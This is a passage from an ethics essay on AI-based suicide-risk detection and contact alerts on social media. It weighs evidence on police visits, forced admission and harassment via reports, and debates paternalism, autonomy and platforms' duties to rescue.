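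There is much less evidence for this harm than for the others. Burke and colleagues did not report whether parents learned anything else from the alert, so it is unclear how much of the damage to trust came from revealing secrets of this kind. If the alert only suggests getting in touch and leaves out the post, the flagged person can decide how much to say.

### Police visits

A recipient who is frightened, or too far away to visit, may call the police. For example, when Raimundo posted lyrics by the band Billy Talent on Facebook while staying in New York, an acquaintance reported the post as suicidal. Police officers came to her hotel room, took away her sharp objects and stayed for two hours. She had attempted suicide years before but wasn't struggling that day. Critics of automated detection often worry that software will misread song lyrics, as this acquaintance did.

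Facebook has the longest public record of prompting police visits over suspicious posts, but it has mostly published only a count of calls to emergency responders. According to MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk*, Facebook's head of safety, Antigone Davis, said that AI monitoring led to about 100 of these calls in its first month and 3,500 in about a year. The count, which averages roughly ten a day over the year, excludes wellness checks that began with a report from another user. The system did not operate in Europe.

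Davis cited the increase as a sign of "how well the technology is working". The increase is not good evidence of that, because calls would also rise if the software had started flagging more people who were in no danger. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, described the same total as people "who needed help", but the company did not say how many of the checks found a real emergency.

Facebook may not have known how its calls to first responders turned out. It told The New York Times for *In Screening for Suicide Risk, Facebook Takes On Tricky Public Health Role* (2018) that it did not track outcomes, for privacy reasons. Its spokesperson gave Marks a slightly different explanation, that first responders usually keep the outcome confidential but occasionally share it. In either case, the company was sending police to people's homes without a reliable way to learn whether this helped.

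There is little independent evidence, and some of it comes from four police reports that The New York Times obtained through freedom of information requests. In May 2018, a man in Rock Hill, South Carolina, was streaming a suicide attempt. Two people had already phoned the police but couldn't say where he was. A Facebook employee described the trees and street sign in the video and gave his phone's coordinates. Officers found him and took him to a hospital, and the police department credited Facebook with helping to locate him.

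Facebook called the police too late to help in two of the other cases. In Mashpee, Massachusetts, police heard about a man's livestream from a neighbouring force just before 5:16 a.m. He had no pulse when officers reached him, and Facebook called at 6:09. In Macon, Georgia, officers had already found a teenager at her home when Facebook called, and she survived. The fourth report was about the woman in Ohio whom an officer took to a hospital although she denied having suicidal thoughts.

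Four reports are far too few to give a success rate, but in them the company was most useful when it knew the man's location and the callers didn't. Contacts who receive an alert won't always know the flagged person's location. A sister may know the address, but an online friend in another country probably doesn't, and can do little except phone a police force that won't know where to go.

Police visits can also turn violent. Marks describes several American cases that began with a call from a relative or from people who had seen something online. In 2014 the mother of Jason Harrison, who had schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, asked Dallas police to help take him to a hospital. He came to the door holding a small screwdriver, and two officers shot and killed him. In January 2018 a caller told police in Kansas that John Albers, a high school student, had threatened suicide on a video call.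 As Albers drove the family minivan out of the garage, an officer fired 13 shots into it, killing him. That May, people contacted the police after seeing two worrying tweets by the former intelligence analyst Chelsea Manning, and three officers entered her flat with guns drawn.

These callers were doing what a worried recipient of a contact alert might do. But we can't work out from a handful of cases how often such visits go wrong. *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* cites a count of 1,362 people with mental health problems whom American police killed between 2015 and August 2020, or 23% of everyone they killed in that period. The count shows that people with mental health problems face a serious danger from the police, but it doesn't measure the risk of a wellness check, because it includes deaths in every kind of encounter and leaves out encounters that ended safely. The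 risk also varies by country, and critics of Facebook's checks argue that it is greatest for Black, Indigenous and other non-white people.

In some countries, a wellness check could lead to prosecution. When Marks wrote in 2019, attempted suicide was a crime in several of the countries where Facebook used its software.

### Forced admission to hospital

A police visit may lead to hospital admission. One Reddit user was hospitalised against his will after he posted about suicidal thoughts, according to MPR News' *Facebook's suicide prevention tools connect friends, test privacy* (2015). The law in many places allows admission without consent because it can keep someone alive through a crisis. Admission can also be traumatic, and Marks points out that a record of suicidal thoughts stays in the person's medical file. Even if the alert was a mistake, a doctor who reads the file years later may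 treat the patient differently, for example by refusing to prescribe strong painkillers after an operation.

Critics often add that suicide risk is especially high just after people enter or leave a psychiatric hospital. Marks cites research that found this pattern and suggests that unnecessary confinement may itself increase the risk. This is possible, but the pattern doesn't prove it, because hospitals admit people who seem to be in danger. Recent patients would probably have a high suicide rate even if admission helped most of them. To measure the effect of admission, researchers would have to compare admitted patients with people who were equally at risk but not admitted.

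The uncertainty matters most for false alarms. Forced admission may greatly help someone close to suicide by keeping them safe for a few days, but a person flagged for quoting a song gains nothing from it and may lose wages, privacy and trust in whoever made the call. When few people are at risk, most alerts are likely to be false alarms, so even a small chance of forced admission after each one can add up to a lot of harm.

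### Suicide reports as a form of harassment

People misuse suicide-prevention tools against users who have shown no sign of risk. In March 2020, Reddit introduced a way to report that another user might be at risk of self-harm or suicide. Reddit sends the reported user a private message with links to mental health services. About two years later, users began to complain that others were using the tool as an insult.

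Know Your Meme's *Reddit Cares Abuse* traces these complaints to January 2022, when users in forums about Korean pop music were reporting people they disagreed with. One user explained that the message was a disguised way to tell someone to kill themselves. In May 2024, complaints rose sharply across Reddit. People described getting the message seconds after posting harmless comments, including one about how cute thresher sharks are, and some suspected that a bot was sending the reports.

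An online encyclopedia of memes is not an ideal source, and it gives no count of false reports. But the complaints came from many forums over more than two years, so the abuse was clearly not a single prank. Reddit lets people block the messages and report misuse, but a user who blocks them to stop the harassment won't get one in a real crisis either. The tool still exists. 988 Lifeline's *Safety Processes on Social Media* tells people who are worried about a Reddit user to report the post, after which Reddit will contact the user confidentially.

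Even a sincere report can hurt the person reported. A Twitter user named Lizzy told The Mighty (2018) that the site treated thinking about suicide and encouraging it as a single issue. The article warned that a person who had tweeted about suicide before might already have a strike against their account, and that another report could isolate them further. The Ringer had described the same problem a year earlier, when users had to mark a suicidal tweet as "abusive or harmful" before they could report it.

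Alerts based on the flagged person's own words are harder to fake than Reddit's reports, because a harasser would need access to the account. But many proposed systems also let other users report a post. In those systems, a false report could alert the victim's mother or employer, whereas on Reddit it produces a private message that is a nuisance to most people. The alert could start a rumour that the victim is suicidal, and the victim might never find out who started it. It would be safer to use reports only to decide which posts a trained reviewer should read first, as Facebook did.

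### Whether alerts prevent attempts or deaths

There is no good evidence that contact alerts either reduce or increase suicide attempts or deaths. Burke and colleagues, who knew of no earlier research on how these alerts affect parents, write of "a lack of data on the validity or usefulness of these alerts". Their survey recorded what parents felt and did, but not whether any child later attempted suicide. In 2022 *Facebook and Suicidal Behaviour* concluded that large, well-designed studies were still needed to find out whether detection on social media lowers the suicide rate.

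Mallory's boyfriend may well have saved a life, but success stories can't show whether alerts work, because for most people who survive after a friend phones, nobody can know what would have happened without the call. David Luxton, a psychologist who has advised Bark, which sells alerts to parents, wanted randomised trials. He told The Ringer that counting how many people click on a link or contact a helpline does not show how effective a tool is.

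The closest evidence on outcomes comes from health care. The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses software to scan veterans' medical records, and offers mental health appointments and other services to those it considers at high risk. The New York Times reported preliminary findings of fewer deaths among veterans in the programme than among those outside it. This is encouraging, but the findings cover deaths from any cause, not just suicide, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. The veterans also got professional care, whereas a person flagged to a contact gets whatever help that friend can give.

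Only a large platform could test whether alerts reduce suicide deaths, because the trial would need millions of participants. About 1 person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year. If alerts prevented a fifth of those deaths, researchers would need to follow roughly 3.5 million people with alerts and 3.5 million without for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard.

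A smaller trial could follow people recently treated in hospital for self-harm, about 16% of whom harm themselves again within a year. Researchers would need only about 1,900 people in each group to detect a fall of a fifth in that rate. Everyone could nominate a contact, and the researchers would switch on the alerts for half of the participants at random. They could ask the flagged people whether the contact had helped, and record how many contacts called the police.

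## Autonomy and the case for acting without permission

Even if a trial showed that contact alerts save lives, people could still disagree about whether an operator may send them without permission, because an alert could help someone and still wrong them. Crisis helplines face the same problem and have dealt with it in different ways. Mishara and Weisstub, in *Resolving Ethical Dilemmas in Suicide Prevention*, contrast Samaritans, which respects a caller's right to decide to die by suicide, with American helplines, which must send emergency help during an attempt even against the caller's will. This makes Radar an odd product for the charity, because it denied Twitter users the control over what happened next that Samaritans gave to callers who said the same things.

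### Soft and hard paternalism

Autonomy is the ability to run your own life by your own reasons and values. *‘É para o seu próprio bem’* ("It's for your own good"; Maar, 2022) uses the bioethicist Tom Beauchamp's definition, which says that autonomous people can understand their situation, appreciate what matters in it and form suitable intentions, and that no irresistible force inside or outside them controls what they do. Decision-making capacity is narrower, because it concerns one decision at one time. A man with depression may manage his money well and still be unable, on a bad night, to judge whether his life could improve.

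The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines an act as paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, is done without their consent, and is done only because the actor believes it will benefit them. An alert that the user never agreed to meets the consent condition and usually the motive condition, but it is less clear that the alert interferes with the user's liberty or autonomy.

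The standard example used to distinguish soft from hard paternalism comes from John Stuart Mill. A man is about to walk across an unsafe bridge, and nobody there can warn him because they don't share a language. A soft paternalist would hold him back to find out whether he knows about the danger. If he knows and wants to cross anyway, even in order to die, the soft paternalist must let him go. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to stop him even then. Soft paternalism therefore permits interference only when a person has not chosen "in a substantially voluntary way" (Arneson 1998, *Paternalism*).

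### The argument for intervening

Most people who defend intervention without consent rely on soft paternalism. They see a suicidal person as more like a man who doesn't know that the bridge is unsafe than one who does. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Suicidal wishes usually come from mental illness or a passing crisis.
2. A wish that comes from illness or a passing crisis does not express the person's settled will.
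3. If someone's wish to do something irreversible does not express their settled will, others may interfere to protect them.
4. So others may usually interfere with a suicidal person without permission.

Good evidence links suicide to illness and crisis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on suicide cites studies in which over 90% of suicidal people had shown symptoms of depression before they died. The final decision is often impulsive, and the impulse often passes without intervention. The philosopher Richard Brandt observed that depression makes people misjudge probabilities and dwell on present suffering instead of possible future goods.

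A related argument is that, since anyone can become depressed, perhaps we would all agree in advance to short interventions to find out whether we were ill and to treat us if we were. This is plausible for a visit from a doctor or a call from a friend, but less so for alerts to any follower who signs up, since fewer than half of the respondents to the *Public Opinions* survey would even let software analyse their posts.

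### Kennedy and Ramirez's objections

In *Suicide, Social Media, and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosophers Kennedy and Ramirez reject each premise of the argument for intervening. They argue against what they call the Orthodox View, which holds that all suicidal desires are irrational and result from mental illness. An objection can refute this view without refuting the more modest argument, which claims only that suicidal desires are usually irrational and usually result from mental illness.

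Kennedy and Ramirez challenge the premise about illness by pointing out that people have many reasons for wanting to die. Some judge that their lives have become worse than death. Others want to protect people, make a political protest or hurt a partner, and a few see suicide as an expression of their freedom. They also object that psychiatry's main diagnostic manual lists suicidal thoughts as a symptom of major depression without requiring clinicians to ask whether the thoughts are reasonable. This would make the link between suicide and illness partly a matter of definition. But the diagnosis also requires low mood or loss of interest, along with several other symptoms, so the definition can't account for the whole link.

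Their cases also vary widely and include a soldier who dies to save his comrades and a patient who refuses life-prolonging treatment. These cases show that choosing to die can be reasonable, but they provide little evidence about the typical person who posts at 3 a.m. that they can't go on.

Kennedy and Ramirez next argue that a wish linked to illness can still be a person's own. On their account, people are rational if they can give reasons that others find intelligible, even if those others disagree. For example, a patient whose depression results from years of trying every treatment without success may still have an intelligible reason to want to die. They add that some countries allow assisted dying, which suggests that many people accept such reasons. They then call it "equally probable" that suicidal desires can be rational, but the laws they cite show only that some are, and nobody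 has a good estimate of how many.

One objection to the premise that others may interfere is about who decides. People disagree, between and within cultures, about whether suicide is wrong and whether others should prevent it. In one survey, South Korean students tended to think suicide was predictable but that nobody had a right to prevent it. A company that applies one standard everywhere therefore imposes mostly Western values on its non-Western users. This is a fair criticism of a single worldwide rule. But students' views on suicide in general are weak evidence of what a suicidal person in Seoul wants from their friends, and a company that never intervenes also takes a side in the disagreement.

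To tell whether a post calls for intervention, Kennedy and Ramirez use four criteria for a rational suicidal wish. They come from Nelson and Ramirez (2017), in *Can Suicide in the Elderly Be Rational?*, which applied them to older patients:

- other people can understand the person's reasons
- the person has realistic information about their life and judges it realistically
- the person is lucid, and illness has not severely compromised their emotions and will
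- the wish fits their values and most important interests.

*The concept of rational suicide* distinguishes two things people mean when they call a suicide rational. They may mean that good reasons support it or that it serves the person's fundamental interests. The four criteria require something close to both.

Software can't check most of this from a post. Facebook built its detection system without information tied to individual users, to protect privacy, so the system could not compare a post with its writer's values. Making that comparison would require far more information about everyone. Kennedy and Ramirez conclude that algorithmic approaches to suicide prevention are "largely unethical".

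That conclusion is too broad for contact alerts. The four criteria are a good reason not to let software decide that a person must be stopped. But an alert can leave that decision to a friend, who may know the person's values better than any company or doctor. A friend can also correct the belief that nobody cares, one of the mistakes that Kennedy and Ramirez say can make a suicidal wish irrational. An alert to a colleague who barely knows the person has neither advantage.

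Kennedy and Ramirez criticize even helpline messages, which they say assume that suicidal desires are irrational and morally wrong. This is hard to accept, because you can offer to talk to someone without having decided that they are irrational, and you might do the same for a friend whose decision you respected. Heyd and Bloch are more moderate in *The Ethics of Suicide*. They find it difficult to refute the idea that suicide can be rational, but think a good deal of intervention is still justified.

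### Ambivalence and the cry for help

Defenders of intervention can reply that few suicidal people simply want to die. Many are ambivalent, wanting both to live and to die. *Suizidale und suizidal kommunizierende Patient:innen* (2025), a set of lecture slides from the German hospital group Oberberg Kliniken, reports that of 393 patients who had survived a suicide attempt, 36% were glad to have survived, 43% were ambivalent and 21% were disappointed. The slides only summarise the research, and the figures can't include those who died. Still, the figures suggest that many people who attempt suicide would want somebody to stop them.

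If part of a person wants to live, an alert could be said to take that part's side. In *The Benefits of Ambivalence and the Context of Suicide Intervention*, Ventham and Coninx think this argument is weaker than it seems, because ambivalence about suicide isn't a sign of faulty reasoning. They argue that any intrusive intervention therefore needs another justification. As a comparison, they describe Aoife, an academic torn between a job in Italy and her family and partner at home. Her ambivalence is a sensible response to two things worth wanting, and nobody would take the decision away from her because of it.

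Ambivalence is a good reason to talk to the person. Ventham and Coninx cite research in which patients whose wish to live was at least as strong as their wish to die were less likely to die by suicide. A friend who strengthens the wish to live may therefore help without overruling the person. According to the *Ambivalence model of suicidality [ABS-model]*, ambivalence accompanies the whole suicidal process, so a friend may have more than one chance to do this.

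Some defenders go further and read a suicidal post as a cry for help. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on suicide says that suicidal people often hope others will intervene, and that they signal this hope. Maar adds that someone determined to die who knew about the monitoring would probably avoid posting, so those who do post are more likely to want someone to notice. Maar's reasoning works only if people know that software is scanning their posts, and most of the people Radar scanned did not. Someone who posts as a cry for help may also want her friends to phone without wanting her manager to find out.

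### Brief interference with people who may be autonomous

Maar argues that brief, limited interference is justified even when the person turns out to be autonomous. Because people who have decided rationally often look much like people who haven't, a bystander has to compare two possible mistakes. Someone left alone during a passing crisis may lose the rest of their life, while interrupting a rational decision delays the person, who can then make the same decision again. Philosophers call this preference for intervening "erring on the side of life." Kelly and Dale (2011), in *Perspektywy etyczne dotyczące samobójstw i ich zapobiegania*, also conclude that short-term intervention is justified in most cases, for instance when the person is ambivalent or an attempt is a cry for help.

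Maar supports this by distinguishing shallow from deep autonomy. Shallow autonomy is the freedom to pursue what you value, while deep autonomy is the ability to reflect on whether those things, or life itself, are worth valuing. Depression mainly damages deep autonomy. A short interruption restricts what a person can do tonight so that they can think properly about it later. However, Maar argues that if an autonomous person still wants to die after doctors have assessed and treated them, others may keep trying to persuade them but must stop using coercion.

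This is a strong argument for holding the man back at the bridge, but contact alerts differ from that case in two ways. First, when few users are at risk, most alerts are likely to be false alarms, and the comparison of mistakes leaves out the people wrongly flagged. Second, you can let go of the man once he has explained himself, but an employer who receives an alert will still remember that the user may have been suicidal.

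Michael Cholbi, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, accepts for the sake of argument that paternalism can justify preventing suicide, but doubts that it often does in practice. In the Blog of the APA's *From Paternalism to Suicide Prevention* (2025), Cholbi says that anyone who wants to act without consent needs good grounds to believe three things:

- the person is likely to attempt suicide
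- the measure works, and works better than one the person would accept
- it will make the person's life better overall, as well as longer.

Cholbi thinks many interventions fail at least one of these tests. Warning signs are wrong far more often than right. A review of over 1,100 randomised trials found that almost all clinical measures had very modest effects. Measures tend to work better when the person cooperates. Forced hospital admission may keep someone alive but leave them with trauma, fewer friends and worse job prospects.

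Contact alerts rely on poor predictions of suicide risk, and nobody knows whether they work. The case for them may be stronger when judged by the person's lifetime well-being, at least when they lead only to a kind phone call. For designers, the comparison with measures the person would accept matters most. If the software could ask the user whom to tell and get an answer in time, alerting somebody else instead would be hard to justify.

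### Whether an alert restricts freedom at all

A defender of alerts could say that all this is irrelevant, because an alert changes who knows something but leaves the flagged person as free to act as before. They can ignore the friend's call or tell the friend to go away. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on suicide says that non-coercive efforts, such as pleading or recommending counselling, need little justification because they interfere only by giving the person reasons.

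The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on paternalism discusses a similar case, in which a wife hides something that her husband might use to harm himself. She acts for his good and without his consent, but it is unclear whether she limits his liberty or autonomy. A contact alert restricts the user's liberty even less, because it doesn't remove anything the user could use for self-harm.

But an alert does take away the flagged person's decision about whether and when to tell this friend. People who value their autonomy usually care a lot about such decisions. McKernan and colleagues, discussing software that might alert a patient's relatives or the police, say that any such alert affects autonomy as well as privacy, because it could lead to a hospital stay. The alert may also be secret. The encyclopedia includes withholding information that a person has a right to among its clear examples of interference,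 and people surely have some right to know that an organisation has told their friends they may be suicidal.

Kennedy and Ramirez call an intervention "soft touch" if it offers help that the user can decline, as a helpline message does, and "hard touch" if it is intrusive and the user has no say in whether it happens, as with a wellness check. Contact alerts don't quite fit either category. The flagged person can't decline the alert, but the alert itself doesn't force them to do anything. The paternalism is mild if the recipient is kind and keeps the matter private, but serious if the recipient calls the police, and the operator can't know in advance which will happen.

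People's entitlement to decide who learns about their suicidal thoughts is a better objection to contact alerts than the right to end one's life. This entitlement applies whether or not the thoughts are rational. A worried phone call does not remove whatever right the person had to end their life.

### Four people who post

Suppose a teenager writes that she will literally die if she has to sit another chemistry exam, and an automated system alerts her contacts. She has no wish to die, so neither soft nor hard paternalism gives anyone a reason to stop her. Mill thought that defenders of paternalism have to justify it when the person is an adult of sound mind, but that its opponents have to justify their position when the person is a child. An adult therefore needs weaker evidence to justify asking a teenager whether she is all right than to justify asking another adult. The alert is still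 a mistake, though, and how much it harms her depends on who receives it. Her best friend will probably laugh, while a strict parent may take her phone away.

The case for acting without permission is strongest in a sudden crisis, such as when a man whose wife left him that afternoon posts that he won't be here tomorrow. His crisis may pass, and he may be too distressed to meet Kennedy and Ramirez's criteria of lucidity and realistic judgement. *Suicide*, an article on how clinical and ethical issues interact, says that a patient's welfare must come first in acute cases like this, and that autonomy should get more weight with some patients who have felt suicidal for a long time. Soft and hard paternalists would both want somebody to reach him quickly, but they could still object to the choice of recipient. An alert to his brother might save his life, but an alert to his wife could make the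 evening worse for both of them.

A woman with terminal cancer might write a calm farewell to her friends. She may be dying of the disease, or she may have arranged an assisted death in a country where it is legal. Her wish could easily meet all four of Kennedy and Ramirez's criteria. A soft paternalist would only need to know that she had chosen freely, and if she had arranged an assisted death, her doctors should already have checked this. A hard paternalist might still want to prevent her death, but an alert would be a poor way to do it. Her close friends probably already know, and an automatic message suggesting that they check on her would be upsetting and useless.

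Software that ignored posts about terminal illness would spare people like her, but it would also miss terminally ill people who are depressed, some of whom would welcome a call. The exemption would also rely on a disputed distinction between terminal and psychiatric illness. *Physician Aid-in-Dying and Suicide Prevention in Psychiatry* argues that if suffering can justify helping a terminally ill person to die, it can also justify helping some people with psychiatric illness, whose suffering can be just as severe. Software that left the cancer patient alone but flagged a person with long-standing, untreatable depression would treat them differently without anyone having defended the difference.

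The hardest case is a young man who told the operator months ago that his family must never hear about his mental health, and who now posts that he wants to die. The argument for intervening is that his wish to die may not express his settled will. That argument doesn't extend to his request, which he made calmly and for his own reasons. For example, he may know that his parents would throw him out if they learned he was gay, which an alert could also reveal. A soft paternalist should therefore respect the request while looking for another way to help him.

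A hard paternalist could reply that his life matters more than his secret. That would be a good reason to tell his family if they were the only people who could reach him and were likely to help. But if they are the source of the danger, even hard paternalism doesn't justify telling them, because that wouldn't serve his good. It would be better to tell a friend or a crisis service.

His request might also come from the illness. Some depressed people ask others not to tell their mother because they believe they have caused her enough trouble, and they may be wrong about how she would feel. Software can't distinguish this from a well-founded fear of violence, but the operator could ask him his reasons when he makes the request, and ask again when he is well. He might then agree to let the operator tell a particular aunt, which would be much better than guessing whom to tell during a crisis.

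## Who has a duty to help, and who is entitled to

Even when an alert would be justified, a particular company or charity may be wrong to send it, and the recipient may have no duty to respond. Most of the debate about senders has concerned Facebook, which nobody had required to look for suicidal users.

One starting point is a textbook of medical ethics by the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. On their account, someone who knows the relevant facts has a duty to rescue another person only if five things are true:

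1. The other person risks serious loss of or damage to their life, health or another basic interest.
2. The rescuer's action is necessary to prevent this, alone or together with other people's.
3. The action will probably prevent it.
4. The action would not bring the rescuer significant risks, costs or burdens.
5. The benefit the other person can expect outweighs any harm, cost or burden to the rescuer.

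A more important duty can override this duty. Beauchamp and Childress do not apply the list to family, friends or people bound by contracts, because close relationships can create greater obligations.

### Alice, Dave and Facebook

Halsband and Heinrichs apply these conditions to two invented cases. In the first, Alice is crossing a deserted bridge when she sees Bob on the wrong side of the railing. She persuades him to climb back, talks with him for a long time and takes him to a psychiatric hospital. All five conditions hold, since Bob's life is in danger, nobody else is there and talking to him requires little sacrifice from Alice. She would have no duty to help if Bob were going to injure her seriously, and the case would be harder to judge if he credibly kept refusing her help.

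In the second case, Dave runs a company that maintains bridges and uses cameras to check them for damage. He sees Carol on camera, climbing over a railing. Like anyone else, he must call the rescue services. But Halsband and Heinrichs think he has no duty to watch the screens constantly for people in danger or to keep staff ready to help them, because few would expect a private maintenance company to pay for that. He might reasonably have to change a camera's angle if this didn't interfere with inspections. If spotting people in danger required many more cameras, the state should provide them, and Dave might have to let it mount them on his equipment.

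Halsband and Heinrichs conclude that Facebook has much the same duties as Dave. It should inform the authorities when it learns that someone is in danger, but it has no duty to search its users' posts. Calling users "friends" doesn't create a special duty either, because friendship involves shared activities and direct contact that millions of Facebook users don't have with one another.

### Whether holding the data creates a duty

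Halsband and Heinrichs rely heavily on the argument that society can't generally expect a private company to pay for such a system, even if Facebook is willing to. This is not very convincing, because the fourth condition concerns the burden on the particular rescuer, and a cost that would ruin Dave might be small for Facebook.

The third condition gives a better reason, because nobody knows whether scanning posts and alerting someone would probably prevent a death. A platform therefore can't yet have a duty of rescue to do it, though a good trial could change that. Even then, the fifth condition weighs the benefit to the person in danger only against the burden on the rescuer. That works on a deserted bridge, where nobody else is affected, but scanning also affects everyone the software wrongly flags, and their interests could outweigh the duty.

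A rescuer must also know the relevant facts. Before a company scans any posts, it knows that some of its users are in danger but not which ones, so storing a post is different from seeing Carol at the railing. Once a reviewer has read a flagged post and judged it serious, the company is in Dave's position and must act.

This seems to let a company avoid the duty by never looking for users at risk. Halsband and Heinrichs partly address this problem by suggesting that Facebook, like Dave, might have to make help possible by cooperating with public bodies. How much it would have to do depends on how well the software works and how many deaths it could prevent.

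### Whether causing the distress creates a duty

People who cause harm usually owe more than bystanders do. Halsband and Heinrichs accept that Facebook could have a special duty to help if using it promoted suicidal thoughts in some young people. But the research they cite links these thoughts only to "problematic" use of social media and the internet, and bad sleep or cyberbullying might explain the link. Some people in crisis also feel better after reconnecting with others online. Halsband and Heinrichs therefore think the evidence is too weak to support a special duty.

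However, a platform can harm a particular user even if social media does no harm on average. Prothro describes Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old who died by suicide after repeatedly seeing posts full of hopelessness and misery. Her Twitter account showed signs that she was getting worse. A platform that keeps showing such material to a child has a much stronger duty to her than Dave has to Carol. Its first duty is to stop showing the material, and alerting her parents would not make up for continuing to recommend it.

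### Why good intentions do not entitle a company to help

Halsband and Heinrichs consider whether Facebook might deserve praise for scanning if it has no duty to do so. They change Dave's case so that he buys better cameras, pays staff to watch them around the clock, and regularly goes to the bridge himself instead of calling the emergency services. They think he is going too far, because most people who have attempted suicide don't want many others to know, and Dave lacks rescue workers' training and duty of confidentiality. In their view, he should have told public officials what his cameras could do and worked out a plan with them.

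The same objection applies more strongly to Facebook, which searches huge amounts of sensitive information. Halsband and Heinrichs therefore deny that its programme is meritorious, meaning good beyond what duty requires. This may be too harsh, since Carol could be very grateful to Dave if he talked her out of suicide. Their argument is more convincing as a claim about whether Facebook is entitled to run the programme, because a generous motive doesn't entitle a company to do work that needs training and confidentiality.

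Halsband and Heinrichs don't want Facebook to stop, though. They would let it interfere with users' privacy if no morally better alternative exists and it restricts autonomy as little as possible. In practice, they would require a company to:

- let independent experts test how well its software works, and whether it makes more mistakes about some groups than others
- bind its reviewers by confidentiality rules like those for health workers
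- keep the names of flagged people secret from others
- get users to accept explicitly, in its terms, that it may call the emergency services if they are at imminent risk.

The company could show its software to a regulator without publishing it, as drug makers do with new medicines. Public bodies would have to set up and enforce these rules. Halsband and Heinrichs criticise the European Union for keeping Facebook's system out without offering a regulated alternative. Their condition about terms of service is the least useful, because few people read the terms.

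Radar would have failed the test of secrecy, because it alerted followers about people who had not agreed to it. Alice's example also supports approaching the person first, since she speaks to Bob rather than phoning his colleagues to tell them where he is standing.

### Facebook's defence and the comparison with medicine

Facebook's own staff have argued for its programme. Pawson, Muriello and colleagues (2018), in *Ethics and artificial intelligence*, cite expert advice that one of the best ways to prevent suicide is contact between someone in distress and people who care about them. They argue that Facebook is in a "unique position" to connect the two because it supports friendships. Callison-Burch, Guadagno and Davis (2017) had already made this argument in *Building a Safer Community With New Suicide Prevention Tools*. Pawson and colleagues also describe the ethical questions that arose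 as the company moved from handling users' reports to searching for posts itself, and how staff tried to balance competing values.

Another part of the defence is speed. Rosen writes in *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* that reports the software marked as urgent reached local authorities twice as quickly as other reports. The company had also consulted mental health organisations and people with personal experience of suicidal thoughts or attempts.

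The argument from friendship is a good reason to help users reach their friends, but a poor one for sending police officers they have never met. It arguably supports contact alerts better than it supports the system Facebook built, although a list of Facebook friends doesn't show which of them care about the user. Facebook's unique position, like Dave's, shows only that it may be able to help.

In 2019 the biostatistician Ian Barnett and the psychiatrist John Torous replied in a medical journal with *Ethics, transparency, and public health at the intersection of innovation*, which calls suicide prevention an example of the dilemma between evidence-based care and innovative research. According to CBS News' *Facebook Screens Posts For Suicide Risk, And Health Experts Have Concerns*, they praised Facebook's ambition but wanted the programme to meet the standards of clinical research, including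 review by outside experts and informed consent. Torous said that users might not realise they "may be experimented on". Facebook had already angered users in 2014, when they learned that its researchers had studied whether seeing positive or negative content changed what people posted.

Facebook answered that it was not collecting health data, because its software did not measure anyone's overall suicide risk or mental health. That claim is hard to accept when the company may send the police to someone's home because of what the software found. Facebook also promised to be more open.

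Barnett and Torous's comparison with research has a weakness. Researchers set out to learn whether something works, whereas Facebook said it did not track what happened after its calls to first responders. If only research needed outside review and consent, a company could avoid both by never measuring its results. David Magnus, a bioethicist at Stanford, told CNN that Facebook was in effect running a public health screening programme outside the rules for health care. This comparison is better because a screening programme should do more good than harm whether or not it counts as research.

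In *On Social Suicide Prevention*, the lawyer James Toomey calls the case for regulating Facebook's software like medicine "misguided and alarmist" and points out that friends and bystanders make mistakes too. That is the right comparison, since without the software people would still depend on someone noticing. But an error in the software could affect thousands of people before anyone found it, rather than the one person affected by a friend's mistake.

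Marks disagrees with Toomey and with Barnett and Torous. In *Why Less Suicide Prediction on Social Media Is More* (The Regulatory Review, 2019), Marks argues that Facebook should monitor its users' mental health less, because the risks are high and the benefits unclear. Much of this dispute is about what to do while nobody knows whether the programme works. If it does, people could die while Facebook waits for proof, but running it without a proper test could keep harming people without anyone finding out.

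### How a charity's position differs

Samaritans exists to help people in distress, so unlike Dave, it couldn't say that this was somebody else's job. On paper it was much better qualified than Facebook. It had trained volunteers, strict confidentiality and, according to Samaritans' *Trust and Empathy Online*, experience of supporting people by email since 1994. It also had no advertising business that might profit from the data.

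But Radar used hardly any of these strengths. Software chose the tweets and subscribers responded, while the charity's trained listeners took no part. Mental Health Today's *Facebook 'robot' moderators deployed on suicide watch* describes an earlier fear that strangers would jump into conversations with "uninformed advice". Subscribers also had no professional rules to follow. *Technology for Our Future* (2020) notes that Dutch psychotherapists, for example, may break confidentiality to protect someone only if they carefully follow certain steps, while technology companies that take on suicide prevention mostly lack such safeguards.

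Samaritans also had no existing relationship with the people whose tweets it scanned. Someone who phones the charity has chosen to talk to it, but a Twitter user may have chosen to talk to other people with depression. The University of Sheffield's *Emotional distress*, which summarises Brownlie's research, advises organisations to learn the norms of an online space before offering help there. People in that space may already look out for one another.

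A charity's motives aren't always purer than a company's. Preventing suicides could improve Facebook's reputation, but charities also benefit from good publicity, and Samaritans launched Radar with an advertising campaign. Samaritans' purpose gives it a stronger reason to help than Facebook has, but it should meet the same standards of testing and confidentiality.

### What an alert asks of its recipient

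Suppose a man gets an unsolicited email at work saying that a former classmate may be suicidal. Under the five conditions he probably has no duty of rescue, since the alert may well be false and a message from him may not prevent anything. But writing to her would take two minutes, and most people would think badly of him if he ignored the email. He should at least get in touch or tell someone closer to her, if he can do so without putting her at risk.

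A sister would owe more than the classmate because of her existing relationship with the user. A subscriber who signed up to receive alerts also owes more, though signing up is hardly a promise to care for anyone who appears in them.

If ten followers get the same email, each may assume that another has responded, whereas Alice knew that nobody else was there. An alert could say how many people have received it and whether any of them has got in touch, but recipients would then learn who else knows.

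Even small duties add up. In the earlier example, about one alert in twelve concerned someone at risk, so a recipient who spent 20 minutes on each alert would spend about four hours for every true one. It would be unfair to expect this indefinitely of someone who never agreed to it, so recipients need an easy way to stop the alerts.

A user's closest contact isn't always a safe person to alert. Prothro discusses Conrad Roy, an American who told his girlfriend about his suicidal thoughts and died after she encouraged him to end his life. An automated alert to his closest contact might well have gone to her.

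### Missed signs and guilt

Friends and relatives have an important role because doctors often don't know about the danger. *Public involvement in suicide prevention* (Owens, Owen and colleagues, 2009) reports that most people who die by suicide are not under the care of specialist mental health services, and that about half have not recently seen their family doctor. But research and campaigns have paid little attention to what ordinary people need in order to help.

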